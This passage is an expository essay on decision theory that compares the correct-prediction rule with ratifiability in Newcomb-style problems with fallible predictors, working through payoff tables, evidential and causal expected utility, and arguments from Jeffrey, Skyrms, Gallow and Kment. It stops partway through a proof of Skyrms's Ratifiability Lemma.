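# Ratifiable acts and self-fulfilling predictions when the predictor can be wrong

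## Acts, predictions and payoffs

Decision theory is the study of how an agent should choose among acts when it does not know everything that affects the outcome. The usual method is to list the acts and the possible states of the world, assign a value to each combination, and choose the act with the highest expected value. In some problems, one of the unknown facts is a prediction of the agent's own choice. A predictor has studied the agent, made the prediction, and set the payoffs based on it before the agent begins to choose. The agent's choice is then evidence about the prediction but cannot affect it, and decision theorists disagree about how the agent should use that evidence.

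One proposal is that an agent should take the act that is best if the predictor has predicted it correctly. Another, ratifiability, is that the agent should take an act it would still prefer after learning that it had chosen that act. The two proposals sometimes conflict. Predictors also make mistakes, so an agent may do worse by trusting a forecast. Comparing the proposals mainly requires a table of payoffs and two ways of averaging them.

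### The payoff table

We write a for an act and p for a prediction, which here means the predictor's forecast of the agent's act. The predictor fixes p before the agent chooses and cannot revise it. The payoff u(a, p) is what the agent gets from doing a when the predictor predicted p. A payoff table has a row for each act, a column for each prediction, and u(a, p) in the corresponding cell. The act and prediction agree on the diagonal from top left to bottom right, and every other cell is a misjudgment, where they differ.

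The standard example is Newcomb's problem, which the physicist William Newcomb devised and the philosopher Robert Nozick first discussed in print in 1969. The agent faces two boxes. A transparent box holds $1,000 in plain view, and an opaque box holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent may take the opaque box alone ("one box") or both ("two boxes"). If the predictor predicted one box, the million is in the opaque box; if the predictor predicted two, the opaque box is empty. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* sets out the four possible results in this form:

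| | Predictor predicted one box | Predictor predicted two boxes |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent takes one box** | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| **Agent takes two boxes** | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Neal (2026), in *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, spells out the conditions of the problem, some of which most discussions leave unstated. The predictor is part of the ordinary physical world and cannot see the future. Once the boxes are filled, the agent has ample time to think and may change its mind, but its thinking cannot change what is in them. It knows everything about the set-up, including how good the predictor is, except the prediction itself. It plays once, so it has no reputation to build for later rounds. It cares only about the money and values each extra dollar as much as the last. Neal treats the condition on dollars as a convenience, since anyone who values money differently could adjust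 the sums to keep the values of the payoffs in the same proportions.

### Accuracy

The predictor's accuracy for an act a is the probability that the prediction is a, given that the agent does a. In general, the probability of a prediction p given an act a is the share of cases with that prediction among the cases in which the agent does a, or P(p | a) = P(p and a) / P(a). For example, if 500 people have taken one box and the predictor had predicted one box for 495 of them, its accuracy for that act is 495/500, or 99%. Accuracy may differ from act to act, though Neal usually assumes the same figure for both acts in Newcomb's problem for simplicity.

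A predictor's accuracy for each act can differ from the share of all its predictions that turn out right. If 99% of a crowd take two boxes and the predictor predicts two boxes for everyone, it is right 99% of the time. Its accuracy is 100% for people who take two boxes and zero for people who take one. The opaque box is always empty, so nobody in the crowd can learn anything about it from their own choice. The philosopher Isaac Levi argued in 1975 that Newcomb's problem has no determinate solution if "highly accurate" means only a high overall score. Neal responds by stating the accuracy requirement separately for each act, so that it measures the predictor's skill rather than the make-up of the crowd.

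When Nozick returned to the problem in Gardner's *Scientific American* column *Reflections on Newcomb's problem* (1974), he asked only for "enormous confidence" in the predictor and gave no number. Later writers usually pick a figure. Yudkowsky and Soares's *Functional Decision Theory* (2017) uses 99%, which makes the arithmetic easy to follow.

### Two kinds of expected utility

The expected utility of an act is the average of its possible payoffs, each weighted by its probability. Eells, in *Rational Decision and Causality*, illustrates this with a dinner guest who must bring one bottle of wine without knowing whether the hosts will serve chicken or beef. White wine is worth 10 with chicken and −10 with beef; red is worth 0 with chicken and 10 with beef. If chicken is 60% likely whatever the guest brings, white has an expected utility of 6 − 4 = 2 and red has 0 + 4 = 4, so the guest should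 bring red. But the hosts may adapt the menu to the bottle. If white makes chicken 90% likely and red makes beef 70% likely, white has an expected utility of 8 and red has 7, so the guest should bring white.

Nobody disputes that the guest should use menu probabilities that vary with the bottle, because the choice of bottle influences the menu. In Newcomb's problem, the probabilities of what is in the opaque box also vary with the act, but the act doesn't influence the contents. The expected payoff can therefore be calculated in two ways, with probabilities that vary with the act or with probabilities that stay the same whichever act is chosen.

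Evidential expected utility weights each payoff by the probability of the prediction given the act:

V(a) = Σ P(p | a) × u(a, p), summed over the predictions p.

At 99% accuracy, the results are:

- one box: 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $0 = $990,000
- two boxes: 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000

Causal expected utility weights each payoff by the probability that the agent now assigns to the prediction, and uses the same weights for every act:

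U(a) = Σ P(p) × u(a, p).

Let x be the agent's present probability that the predictor predicted one box. Taking one box then has a causal expected utility of $1,000,000x. Taking both boxes has a causal expected utility of $1,001,000x + $1,000(1 − x) = $1,000,000x + $1,000, which is $1,000 higher whatever x is.

The gap between the acts does not depend on x, but the level of both figures does, and x depends in turn on what the agent expects of itself. An agent that trusts the 99% figure and gives itself a probability q of taking one box should set x = 0.99q + 0.01(1 − q). Three cases show the range:

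| Agent's probability of taking one box | Probability that the predictor predicted one box | Causal expected utility, one box | Causal expected utility, two boxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Almost 0 | 0.01 | $10,000 | $11,000 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | $500,000 | $501,000 |
| Almost 1 | 0.99 | $990,000 | $991,000 |

The two evidential figures are in different rows of this table. The $990,000 for one box is in the bottom row, where the agent expects to take one box, and the $11,000 for two boxes is in the top row, where it expects to take two. An evidential reasoner compares across rows because its view of the prediction changes with the act it is considering, whereas a causal reasoner compares the acts within a single row.

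The first column includes the word "almost" because the formula for P(p | a) divides by P(a). If an agent is already certain that it will take two boxes, P(a) is zero for taking one box, so P(p | a) and the evidential expected utility of that act are undefined.

In *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory*, Sjölander (2026) puts the contrast in statistical terms, using a population of agents. The evidential quantity is the average payoff among agents who in fact do a. The causal quantity is the average payoff if an outside intervention made every agent do a and changed nothing else except through the effects of a. In Newcomb's problem, people who take one box are mostly rich. But if an intervention made everyone take one box after the predictor had filled the boxes, nobody would become richer, and everyone who had been about to take two boxes would lose $1,000.

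As Lewis explains in *Why Ain'cha Rich?* (1981), one-boxers see a choice between $1 million and $1,000, because they expect to be millionaires only if they take one box. Two-boxers, Lewis among them, answer that the million is either already there or not, so the agent has no say over it, and anyone who takes one box ends up $1,000 poorer than if they had taken both. According to Isaacs and Levinstein's *Evidential Decision Theory and the Ostrich* (2024), evidential and causal decision theory both look for the act with the best spread of outcomes, and differ only in that causal theorists require the agent to hold fixed whatever lies outside its control.

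Of the first 148 readers who wrote to *Scientific American* about Newcomb's problem, 89 favored taking one box and 37 favored taking both. Most of the rest thought the conditions impossible or the idea of such a predictor contradictory. By Neal's count, the debate has gone on for fifty-seven years without a consensus.

### Best responses and mixed acts

An act is a best response to a prediction if no other act has a higher payoff in that prediction's column of the payoff table. In Newcomb's problem, taking both boxes is the best response to a prediction of one box ($1,001,000 against $1,000,000) and to a prediction of two ($1,000 against $0), so it dominates taking one. The textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* illustrates this with a friend who has seen inside the opaque box and wants the agent to get as much money as possible. Whatever the friend saw, they would advise taking both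 boxes. Similarly, an act is a best response to a belief about the prediction if it has the highest causal expected utility under that belief.

Nozick also rearranged the same four payoffs into columns for "the predictor is right" and "the predictor is wrong". Taking one box then pays $1,000,000 in the first column and $0 in the second, while taking two pays $1,000 and $1,001,000, so neither act dominates. If the predictor is equally accurate for both acts, the probabilities of these columns do not depend on what the agent does, and a 99% probability for the first column heavily favors taking one box. The agent compares its acts while holding the prediction fixed in the original table, but while holding the predictor's success fixed in the rearranged one.

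Weatherson (2024) points out in *Why Ain't Evidentialists Rich?* that if the predictor is accurate enough, an evidential reasoner can ignore wrong predictions and compare only the diagonal cells, where the prediction matches the act. Causal theorists compare acts within each column, and they all agree when one act is the best response to every prediction, as in Newcomb's problem. In other tables, where each act is the best response to a prediction of that act, Weatherson finds four different verdicts among causal theorists.

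An agent can also choose a mixed act, which leaves the choice to a chance device with set probabilities over the acts, such as a coin toss between taking one box and taking two. If the agent's belief about the prediction stays fixed, the causal expected utility of a mixed act is the weighted average of the expected utilities of the acts in the mixture, so it can never be higher than that of the best act. In Newcomb's problem, tossing a fair coin is worth $500 less than taking both boxes.

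Mixed acts matter mainly because the predictor may foresee that the agent will toss a coin without foreseeing how it will land. Nozick closed this loophole by stipulating that a predictor who expects the agent to choose at random leaves the opaque box empty. If the predictor foresees a coin toss, the agent then gets $1,000 or nothing with equal chances. This averages $500, less than the $1,000 it would get by taking both boxes as predicted. Without such a penalty, an agent may do best by choosing at random, as Neal shows for a predictor who runs several unreliable simulations of the agent's thinking.

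Some philosophers think that a perfect predictor would end the dispute, since it would never err and the agent would in effect be choosing between $1,000,000 and $1,000. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry rejects this because, even then, an agent who took one box would have done better by taking both. A fallible predictor does sometimes err, and an agent that looks only at the diagonal, where the prediction is right, ignores those cases. In Newcomb's problem, an agent that trusts the prediction, takes one box and finds it empty loses only the $1,000 in the other box. With different payoffs in the same cells, it could lose $1,000,000. The questions are then whether an agent may reason as if the prediction is right, and what it loses if the prediction is wrong.

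## Choosing the act that is best if correctly predicted

The correct-prediction rule uses only the diagonal of the payoff table. For each act a, the agent looks up u(a, a), the payoff of a when it is correctly predicted, and chooses the act with the highest value. In Newcomb's problem, the agent takes one box, since $1,000,000 is more than $1,000. Changing the off-diagonal payoffs or the predictor's accuracy would not change the choice.

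### Agreement with evidential expected utility

If the predictor never errs, the probability that it predicted a, given that the agent does a, is 1. The evidential expected utility of a is then u(a, a), the utility of doing a when a was predicted, so the correct-prediction rule gives the same choice as evidential decision theory. At 99% accuracy the two still agree in Newcomb's problem, but with larger payoffs for wrongly predicted acts, a small error rate can reverse the evidential ranking.

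In *Decision and Foreknowledge*, Gallow describes a case that isolates the disagreement with causal theorists. The agent chooses between a left box and a right box. Each box holds $100 if the predictor predicted left and $10 if it predicted right. The agent is certain that the prediction is accurate. A correctly predicted choice yields $100 for left and $10 for right, so the correct-prediction rule and evidential decision theory both favor left. An agent that gives itself a probability q of going left assigns both acts the same causal expected utility, 100q + 10(1 − q) dollars, so a causal theorist is indifferent.

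Skyrms (1990), in *Ratifiability and the Logic of Decision*, relates the two kinds of expected utility by an identity. The evidential expected utility of an act equals its causal expected utility calculated with the probabilities the agent would have on learning that it would do that act. (Ratifiability compares all the acts under a single set of such probabilities.)

Causal and evidential expected utility can rank acts differently, as in Skyrms's example of a nice demon, which rewards the agent for acting as predicted. A match on act 1 is worth 1, a match on act 2 is worth 2, and a mismatch is worth nothing. If the agent is 90% sure it will do act 1 and certain that the demon is right, act 1 has a causal expected utility of 0.9 and act 2 only 0.2. The diagonal payoffs of 1 and 2, which are also the evidential expected utilities, favor act 2. Further deliberation need not make the two calculations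 agree. Skyrms points out that an agent that raised the probability of a mismatch above zero partway through deliberation would expose itself to a pair of bets that lose money whatever happens. The evidential utilities therefore stay at 1 and 2 as long as both acts remain open, while the causal utilities end at 1 and 0 if the agent settles on act 1.

### The likeness to a Stackelberg leader

Skyrms credits Walliser (1988) with connecting evidential expected utility to the Stackelberg equilibrium, an idea from economics. In Heinrich von Stackelberg's model of competition, one firm, the leader, sets its output first, and a rival, the follower, observes this and responds. The leader works out how the follower would respond to each possible output and chooses the output that does best given that response. If r(a) is the follower's response to a, the leader maximizes u(a, r(a)). When the response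 to each act is the matching "prediction", r(a) = a, and the leader maximizes u(a, a).

Suppose someone fills the opaque box in Newcomb's problem only after watching the agent make a binding choice. Causal theorists would then also take just one box, because the choice would determine the contents. Likewise, an agent that could move first, while the nice demon watched, would choose act 2 and get 2.

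The leader has an advantage only if it can't take back its move. If it could commit to one box, wait for the million to go in and then take both, it would leave with $1,001,000. The agent in the original problem always chooses after the predictor has acted, since the contents of the boxes are fixed before it starts to think. Anyone who recommends the correct-prediction rule has to explain why this agent should reason as if it moved first.

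### The argument from the diagonal

The usual explanation is a short argument:

1. Whatever I do, the predictor will have predicted it.
2. So outcomes off the diagonal cannot occur.
3. So I should pick the act with the best outcome that can occur.

William Lane Craig, who uses Newcomb's problem to illustrate the puzzle of divine foreknowledge and human freedom, holds that a properly constructed payoff table shows that taking one box is right. The dialogue *Newcomb University* satirizes people who act for the sake of the cells missing from such a table, those where the prediction is wrong. In the dialogue, electrical outlets scan the brains of passers-by and choose a program before anyone touches them. A character called Causey reasons that touching an outlet is guaranteed to do better than not touching it, so he touches one and gets a shock. A wonderful melody and a stronger shock are also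 possible in principle, but nobody has received either.

Premise 1 could mean that the prediction matches the act the agent in fact does, which we can call actual correctness. Or it could mean that, for every act the agent might do, the prediction would have matched that act if the agent had done it. This second condition, counterfactual correctness, is much stronger.

Suppose the predictor predicted two boxes and the agent takes two. The prediction is actually correct, and the agent gets $1,000. Taking one box instead would have yielded $1,000,000 if the prediction is counterfactually correct, and nothing if the contents would have stayed the same. Actual correctness is compatible with both possibilities, because it guarantees only that the outcome that occurs is on the diagonal. An agent comparing two acts must also consider the outcome that will not occur, so the argument needs counterfactual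 correctness to place that outcome on the diagonal too.

The evidence for a predictor's skill is normally a record of past cases. In Yudkowsky's *Newcomb's Problem and Regret of Rationality*, the predictor has been right on each of 100 observed occasions. Each entry in the record pairs a prediction with what somebody did. A long record that includes both acts is good evidence that the next person to take both boxes will find the opaque one empty. But nobody has observed what a particular person who took one box would have found if they had taken both.

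Leslie (1991) imagines a more impressive record, in which the narrator has faced the boxes twenty thousand times, deciding at the last moment and often as randomly as possible, and the predictor has been right every time. Experimenters assign treatments at random to learn what would have happened otherwise, so this record comes closer to testing that. If the choices were truly random and did not depend on the past, the match between predictions and choices would be evidence that the contents depend on the choice. But the predictor may have found a way to calculate choices that only seem random to the person making them. Leslie's predictor signs its messages "Professor Laplace", after the mathematician who imagined an intellect able to calculate the whole future from the present. In that case, the contents of the boxes could have been the same whatever the narrator chose.

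### When an oracle reports the future

Gallow examines the same gap through foreknowledge, which is knowledge of the future that is caused by future events. An oracle might have it by seeing the future as other people remember the past. In one of Gallow's cases, which earlier writers also discussed, a pauper about to go into battle can spend their life savings on armor. The chance of survival is 90% with armor and 10% without. The pauper values life at 10 and the savings at 1. The oracle announces that the pauper will survive.

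If the oracle's prediction of survival would be true with or without armor, going without it would be better, with a value of 11 rather than 10. But suppose the pauper buys the armor and survives, as the oracle predicted. Without it, the pauper would have had a 90% chance of dying and an expected value of 0.1 × 11 + 0.9 × 1 = 2. The prediction was correct, but it gave no information about how the pauper would have fared without armor.

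In another case, the agent must flip either a black coin, which lands heads two times in three, or a white coin, which lands tails two times in three. Flipping the black coin also commits the agent to a bet that pays $90 on heads and loses $90 on tails. The oracle says that the coin the agent flips will land tails. If the agent flips the white coin, the oracle's statement was about that coin, so the bet on the black coin would not necessarily have lost. Flipping the black coin would have been worth $30 on average.

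Gallow also discusses a case in which the agent's choice affects nothing the agent cares about. Santa has left a toy for the agent and a lump of coal for the agent's sister, or the other way round. The agent must put a decorative sticker on one of the gifts, and an oracle reports that the gift with the sticker will contain the toy. If the agent wants the toy, should it put the sticker on its own gift?

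Before hearing the oracle, the agent gives equal probability to the four combinations of toy and sticker. Orthodox causal theorists first take the oracle's report into account, which leaves two combinations at 50% each: toy and sticker both on the agent's side, or both on the sister's. They then suppose each placement of the sticker while leaving Santa's gifts alone. The philosopher Christopher Hitchcock's theory reverses the order, so that the agent first supposes a placement and then applies the oracle's report to the result. With the toy worth 1, the figures are:

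| | Sticker on agent's gift | Sticker on sister's gift |
|---|---|---|
| **Apply the report, then suppose the act** | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| **Suppose the act, then apply the report** | 1 | 0 |

Hitchcock's order assumes counterfactual correctness, since it treats the oracle's report as correct under every act the agent considers. The same order would produce the correct-prediction rule if it were applied to an ordinary predictor, but Hitchcock's theory agrees with orthodox causalists about ordinary predictions. Gallow favors the orthodox calculation for both oracles and ordinary predictors. If the sister paid $90 to have the sticker on her own gift, someone who could see inside the gifts would know she was wasting her money, whichever gift held the toy. Effingham and Price have argued that information about the future can make the evidential choice rational in some Newcomb problems with time travel,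 but Bourne and Caddick Bourne reply that neither argument is compelling.

### Whether the past may vary with the act

A backtracking counterfactual changes the past to fit a different present. Noonan, in *Two-boxing is irrational*, borrows an example about someone who always insists on eight hours' sleep. "If I had got up at six, I would have gone to bed at ten" is easy to hear as true of that person, though getting up early does not cause an early night. A backtracking reading of premise 1 would let the prediction vary with the act in the same way.

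Allan Gibbard and William Harper, who developed an early version of causal decision theory, ruled out such readings. On their account, if the agent takes two boxes, the statement "if I took one box, the predictor would have predicted it" is false, even if the predictor is always right in fact. The corresponding statement about taking two boxes is likewise false if the agent takes one. Horgan (1981), in *Counterfactuals and Newcomb's problem*, defended the backtracking reading. This reading holds the predictor's success fixed, as Nozick's rearranged table does, so the agent would get the diagonal payoff for whichever act it did.

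Noonan doubts that Gibbard and Harper describe ordinary English correctly, but allows them to stipulate the meaning they want. People use both backtracking and non-backtracking counterfactuals, so grammar alone cannot settle which kind should guide a choice. Carlson (1998) writes in *Fischer on backtracking and Newcomb's problem* that many people think the solution to Newcomb's problem depends on whether the backtracking counterfactuals are true. John Martin Fischer disagreed, arguing that a two-boxer could accept them and still rely on the dominance argument. Carlson finds Fischer's argument ingenious but unsuccessful.

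A forum exchange on a related betting problem shows that an agent can choose badly if it assumes a prediction would be correct whichever act it chose. The Yankees beat the Red Sox in 90% of games. A bet on the Yankees pays 1 if they win and loses 2 if they don't, while a bet on the Red Sox pays 2 if they win and loses 1 if they don't. Before the bet, an oracle tells the agent whether it will win its bet. Suppose the agent takes this prediction to hold for either bet. If told "you will win", it prefers the Red Sox, since winning 2 is better than winning 1. If told "you will lose", it still prefers the Red Sox, since losing 1 is better than losing 2. But always betting on the Red Sox loses 0.7 per game on average, while always betting on the Yankees gains 0.7.

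Leong (2021), in *Oracle predictions don't apply to non-existent worlds*, traces the problem to the assumption that the prediction would be correct whichever bet the agent made. An oracle can truthfully say "you will win" if it knows that the Yankees will win and that the agent will back them on hearing this. It doesn't have to consider what would happen if the agent heard the same words and backed the Red Sox. For some agents, neither prediction would be true. If the Yankees are going to win, and the agent would back the Red Sox on hearing "you will win" and the Yankees on hearing "you will lose", the agent's response would make either prediction false.

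Leong thinks this also undermines the case for taking two boxes, since the oracle would have made a different prediction for an agent disposed to act differently. But Leong concedes that the post does not show this for predictions the agent never hears, as in Newcomb's problem.

In the comments, Vladimir Nesov replies that the agent normally does not know which acts the prediction would be correct for. If it knew, it could deliberately choose an act for which the prediction was false. Without that knowledge, it has no obvious way to use the prediction when comparing acts. Nesov proposes stipulating that the prediction is correct for every act under consideration, even though it may not be. Deliberation already involves a similar pretence, because an agent running a fixed algorithm will do only one act but imagines doing several. Nesov admits that both are "similarly sketchy". Stipulating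 correctness would supply the premise that the diagonal argument needs, but in the baseball bets it brings back the losing advice. Anyone who adopts the stipulation still needs a reason to use it in one problem and not the other.

### The causal theorist's answer

A causal theorist can accept that the predictor will turn out to be right and still reject the rule. Outcomes in which the prediction is wrong will not occur, but that does not mean the agent could not have brought one about. In Gallow's example, an agent chooses between a guaranteed $1 and a guaranteed $100, and the oracle announces that the agent will take the $1. The agent should still take the $100, because the announcement changes neither what the agent wants nor what each act would bring about. If the oracle is right, the agent will act irrationally. Similarly, knowing that you will oversleep and miss an important meeting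 doesn't make getting up impossible or pointless.

According to Gallow, the diagonal appeals to people because they confuse control over their beliefs with control over the world. In the case of the left and right boxes, an agent that leans toward left becomes more confident that both boxes hold $100, but it controls only its confidence and not the money. An evidential reasoner would pay up to $90 for the left box, even though a friend who could see inside both would know that the right box held the same amount and was free.

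Noonan replies that the two-boxer has no intelligible aim. Someone who has decided to take one box can say that they aim to get a million dollars, but someone who has decided to take two expects only $1,000 and can say only that they want more than they *would* get by taking one. Noonan holds that such an aim justifies an act only if it leads to another aim that the person can state without "would". For example, a negotiator who wants to beat what a rival would have made, and thinks the rival would have made $1 million, has the plain aim of making more than $1 million, which rules out a deal worth $900,000. The committed two-boxer believes the opaque box is empty, so their plain aim is to make more than $0, and taking one box serves that aim just as well. The requirement for a plain aim is the weak point, because causal theorists think that choosing an act consists in comparing what it would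 bring with what the alternatives would bring. They therefore have little reason to accept a principle that forbids resting a choice on that comparison alone.

### A past that rules out misjudgment

Ahmed (2015), in *Infallibility in the Newcomb Problem*, argues that it is irrational to treat a perfect predictor as a special case, and that the temptation to do so comes from a well-documented cognitive illusion. Kment, in *Decision, Causality, and Pre-Determination*, agrees that certainty about the predictor is not enough to justify an exception, but defends one on other grounds. Kment's argument is the best defense of the rule, though it covers only some cases.

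Kment starts from a bet that Ahmed devised. The agent is certain that the past and the laws of nature together determine everything it does, and it must either raise its arm or keep it down. The payoffs are:

| | Past and laws require raising it | Past and laws require keeping it down |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent raises arm** | −$1 | $10 |
| **Agent keeps arm down** | −$10 | $1 |

Raising the arm pays more in both columns, and the agent cannot influence the past or the laws, so under standard causal theories it should raise its arm. But the agent is certain to lose $1 if it raises its arm and to gain $1 if it keeps it down. Ahmed and Kment both conclude that the agent should keep its arm down. The past and the laws take the place of a predictor here, and a wrong prediction would contradict facts the agent already accepts.

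Kment's general principle is that an agent certain of a fact that its decision does not causally affect must remain certain of that fact when it supposes doing any of its acts. In the arm case, this excludes the off-diagonal cells. In an ordinary Newcomb problem it does not, because the match between prediction and act depends partly on the act. The principle does exclude those cells if the agent is certain that past facts and natural laws guarantee a correct prediction and the corresponding contents of the box. Taking one box is then worth $1,000,000 and taking two is worth $1,000, as on the diagonal. An agent certain that nothing outside its influence determines its choice should take two boxes, even if it is certain that the predictor is right. An agent unsure whether its choice is determined should combine the evidential and causal calculations, weighting them by how likely it thinks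 each possibility is.

One objection is that the advice changes too abruptly. Suppose an agent is 99% confident in the predictor and thinks the million is equally likely to be there or not. If the agent is certain that the past makes one of its acts 99.99% likely without settling the matter, then on Kment's theory taking one box is worth $500,000 and taking both is worth $501,000. If it becomes certain that the past settles the matter completely, the values jump to $990,000 and $11,000. Kment replies that the agent should judge each act on the assumption that the act is compatible with the facts the agent can't influence. If those facts completely determine the act, the assumption implies which act the agent will do, and so what the predictor probably predicted. If they make one act only 99.99% likely, both acts remain possible, so the assumption doesn't indicate what was predicted. This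 explains the jump, but anyone who doubts that such a small difference should matter so much will also doubt the assumption.

James Joyce, a defender of causal decision theory, disputes the verdict on a variant of the arm bet in which the agent is highly confident, but not certain, that its act is determined. Joyce argues that an agent whose act is determined has no real choice, so the agent should deliberate as if its act were not determined, and raise its arm. Kment replies that the past might determine an act by determining that the agent genuinely decides to do it.

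As Fusco explains, causal theorists hold that supposing an act should not change the probability of anything causally independent of it. Adam Elga argues that no way of supposing acts can both give the intuitively right answer in a bet on the laws of nature and recommend taking two boxes in a Newcomb problem whose payoffs depend on the same laws. If Elga is right, a causal theorist who wants to take two boxes in every such problem must accept a counterintuitive answer about the bet.

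## Ratifiable acts

Richard Jeffrey set out evidential decision theory in *The Logic of Decision* (1965). The theory treats acts, states and outcomes as propositions and ranks acts by their evidential expected utility, so it needs no notion of cause. Newcomb's problem was awkward for such a theory. In the chapter *Decision*, Jeffrey describes such problems as ones in which people see their acts as mere symptoms of conditions they would promote or prevent if they could. In Newcomb's problem, taking one box is a symptom of the opaque box being full but doesn't cause it to be full.

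According to Skyrms, examples like this convinced Jeffrey that the act with the highest evidential expected utility is not always the one to choose. The second edition of the book (1983) therefore added a requirement that the chosen act be ratifiable. The encyclopedia entry *Jeffrey, Richard Carl* presents this as an answer to the causal theorists, who wanted to include causes in the theory. Jeffrey hoped to reach their verdict on Newcomb's problem without including them.

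The idea is that an agent should judge its acts by the beliefs it will have once it has decided. Jeffrey also put this "romantically", in a line Sobel quotes in *Metatickles and Ratificationism* (1986): "Choose for the person you expect to be when you have chosen."

### Deciding and performing

Jeffrey distinguished deciding to do an act from performing it. People nearly always do what they have finally decided to do, but a stroke or a passing truck could prevent them. This distinction lets an agent evaluate taking two boxes on the supposition that it has decided to take one, because taking two still has a small positive probability. If the agent instead supposed that it actually takes one box, taking two would have a probability of zero, and its evidential expected utility would be undefined.

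Sobel writes a* for the decision to do a. Let V(b | a*) be the evidential expected utility that b would have if the agent learned that it had decided on a. An act a is ratifiable in Jeffrey's sense if V(a | a*) is at least as high as V(b | a*) for every act b.

Jeffrey tried this out on the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which two prisoners in separate cells must each confess or stay silent. The payoffs are years in prison with a minus sign:

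| | Other prisoner confesses | Other prisoner stays silent |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent confesses** | −4 | 0 |
| **Agent stays silent** | −10 | −1 |

Each prisoner is almost certain that the other will make the same choice. The evidential expected utility is then about −1 for silence and about −4 for confession, so evidential decision theory recommends silence. Jeffrey thought this was bad advice, since confessing is better whatever the other prisoner does.

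To apply the new test, Jeffrey assumed that once a prisoner knows their own decision, what they actually do gives them no further evidence about the other prisoner. If the prisoner decides to confess, the other almost certainly confesses too, and confessing is better than staying silent (−4 versus −10). If the prisoner decides to stay silent, the other almost certainly stays silent too, and confessing is still better (0 versus −1), so only confession is ratifiable.

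Bas van Fraassen suggested a variant in which whatever might stop one prisoner from carrying out a decision would probably affect the other in the same way. If a prisoner decided to confess but ended up silent, that would be evidence that the other had also slipped. Silence would then have a payoff of about −1, compared with −4 for confessing as planned, so confession is no longer ratifiable. Silence is ratifiable, because a prisoner who decided on silence but somehow confessed would expect the other to have done the same.

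Jeffrey still thought that confessing was right, and conceded in the second edition that ratifiability gives the right answer in many troublesome cases but not in all. Sobel finds van Fraassen's variant hard to believe. Because the test supposes a *final* decision, a slip would have to be something like a stroke or a secret dose of a truth drug, not a change of mind, and there is little reason to expect that to happen either to both prisoners or to neither. But Sobel accepts that the case is possible, and one possible case is enough to refute a rule that should hold for every decision.

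### Skyrms's definition

Skyrms supposes the act itself and compares the alternatives by causal expected utility. Let

U(b | a) = Σ P(p | a) × u(b, p), summed over the predictions p.

U(b | a) is the causal expected utility that b would have if the agent learned that it would do a. An act a is ratifiable if U(a | a) ≥ U(b | a) for every act b. The agent sets its probabilities for the predictions by supposing that it does a, then uses those same probabilities to evaluate every alternative. U(b | a) is defined even though supposing a gives b probability zero, because the formula never divides by the probability of b.

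This test gives the same result even if a prisoner might fail to carry out a decision. If one prisoner confesses, the other almost certainly does too, and that probability stays fixed when the first prisoner evaluates staying silent. Confession therefore passes in both Jeffrey's original case and van Fraassen's variant.

The definition requires the agent to first identify the states that its acts cannot influence, so it does not achieve Jeffrey's aim of doing without causes. Skyrms points out that an agent able to do this can find the right act more simply by maximizing causal expected utility. He thinks ratifiability matters more for the questions it raises about deliberation, self-knowledge and equilibrium than as a repair to evidential decision theory. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, James Joyce argues that even the motivation for Jeffrey's own version appeals to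 causal relations.

Other causal theorists adopted much the same definition. William Harper and Paul Weirich also supposed that the agent performs the act, rather than that the agent decides to perform it, since the act and the decision can differ in value. For example, driving through a flooded stretch of highway may be the fastest way home, but deciding to do so is unwise if the water may be deep enough to swamp the car. In the early 1980s, according to Schwarz's *Back to ratificationism?*, a popular response to apparent counterexamples to causal decision theory was to add a ratifiability requirement. Under one version of the resulting rule, the agent should choose the ratifiable act with the highest expected utility.

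The test also applies to policies, which specify what an agent does in each situation it might face. *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?* (2024) counts a policy as ratifiable if an agent that expects to follow it has no causal reason to deviate.

### Comparison with the correct-prediction rule

If the predictor never errs, supposing a makes it certain that the prediction was a, so U(b | a) is simply u(b, a). The two rules can then be written side by side. An act a passes

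- the correct-prediction rule if u(a, a) ≥ u(b, b) for every b
- ratifiability if u(a, a) ≥ u(b, a) for every b.

The correct-prediction rule and ratifiability both start from the same diagonal cell of the payoff table. The correct-prediction rule compares that cell with the others on the diagonal, so the prediction changes along with the act. Ratifiability compares it with the others in its column, so only the act changes.

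In Newcomb's problem, if the predictor predicted one box, taking one box yields $1,000,000 and taking both yields $1,001,000. If it predicted two boxes, taking one yields $0 and taking both yields $1,000. Taking both is therefore worth $1,000 more under any belief about the prediction. An agent that learned it was going to take one box would prefer to take both, while an agent that learned it was going to take both would not want to switch. Taking both boxes is thus the only ratifiable act, however accurate the predictor is.

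With a perfect predictor, the act favored by the correct-prediction rule is ratifiable exactly when it is also a best response to its own prediction. The cell where that act is correctly predicted must therefore have the highest payoff both on the diagonal and in its column. In Newcomb's table, one-boxing has the highest payoff on the diagonal, $1,000,000, but it is not ratifiable because two-boxing pays $1,001,000 when one-boxing is predicted.

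A small change to the payoffs can remove the conflict. Suppose the agent must pay a fine of $2,000 if it takes both boxes after a prediction of one. Taking both then yields $999,000 in that column, so taking one box becomes ratifiable. Taking two boxes is still the best response to a prediction of two, so ratifiability permits either act, while the correct-prediction rule requires taking one box. The two rules single out the same act only if the act with the highest diagonal payoff is the only act that is a best response to its own prediction.

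The rules also differ in how many acts they permit. When the diagonal is finite, choosing the act with the highest payoff on it permits exactly one act unless there is a tie. Ratifiability may permit several acts with very different payoffs, and in some problems it permits none.

### What an agent that knows itself will do

Skyrms proves that an agent cannot go wrong by causal standards if it does an act that stays ratifiable up to the moment of choice. Suppose the agent becomes certain that it will do a, and that its probabilities for each prediction given a change continuously as it deliberates. If another act b had a higher causal expected utility at the moment of choice, U(b | a) would be higher than U(a | a) at that moment, because the agent is by then certain of a. By continuity, U(b | a) would also have been higher shortly before, so a would not have been ratifiable then.

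A second result, the Ratifiability Lemma, concerns what an agent can foresee about its own choice. The agent has not yet decided. It is about to learn one of a finite number of results, will update its probabilities on that result, and will then do whatever has the highest causal expected utility. It knows all this about itself, and it also knows which act it would choose after each result, including how it would break a tie. Skyrms shows that such an agent is already certain that it will do an act that is ratifiable by its present beliefs. The proof has four steps:

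1. After each possible result e, the agent does a particular act, which has the highest causal expected utility given e.
2. Learning that it will do a is therefore equivalent to learning that the result is one of those that lead it to a.
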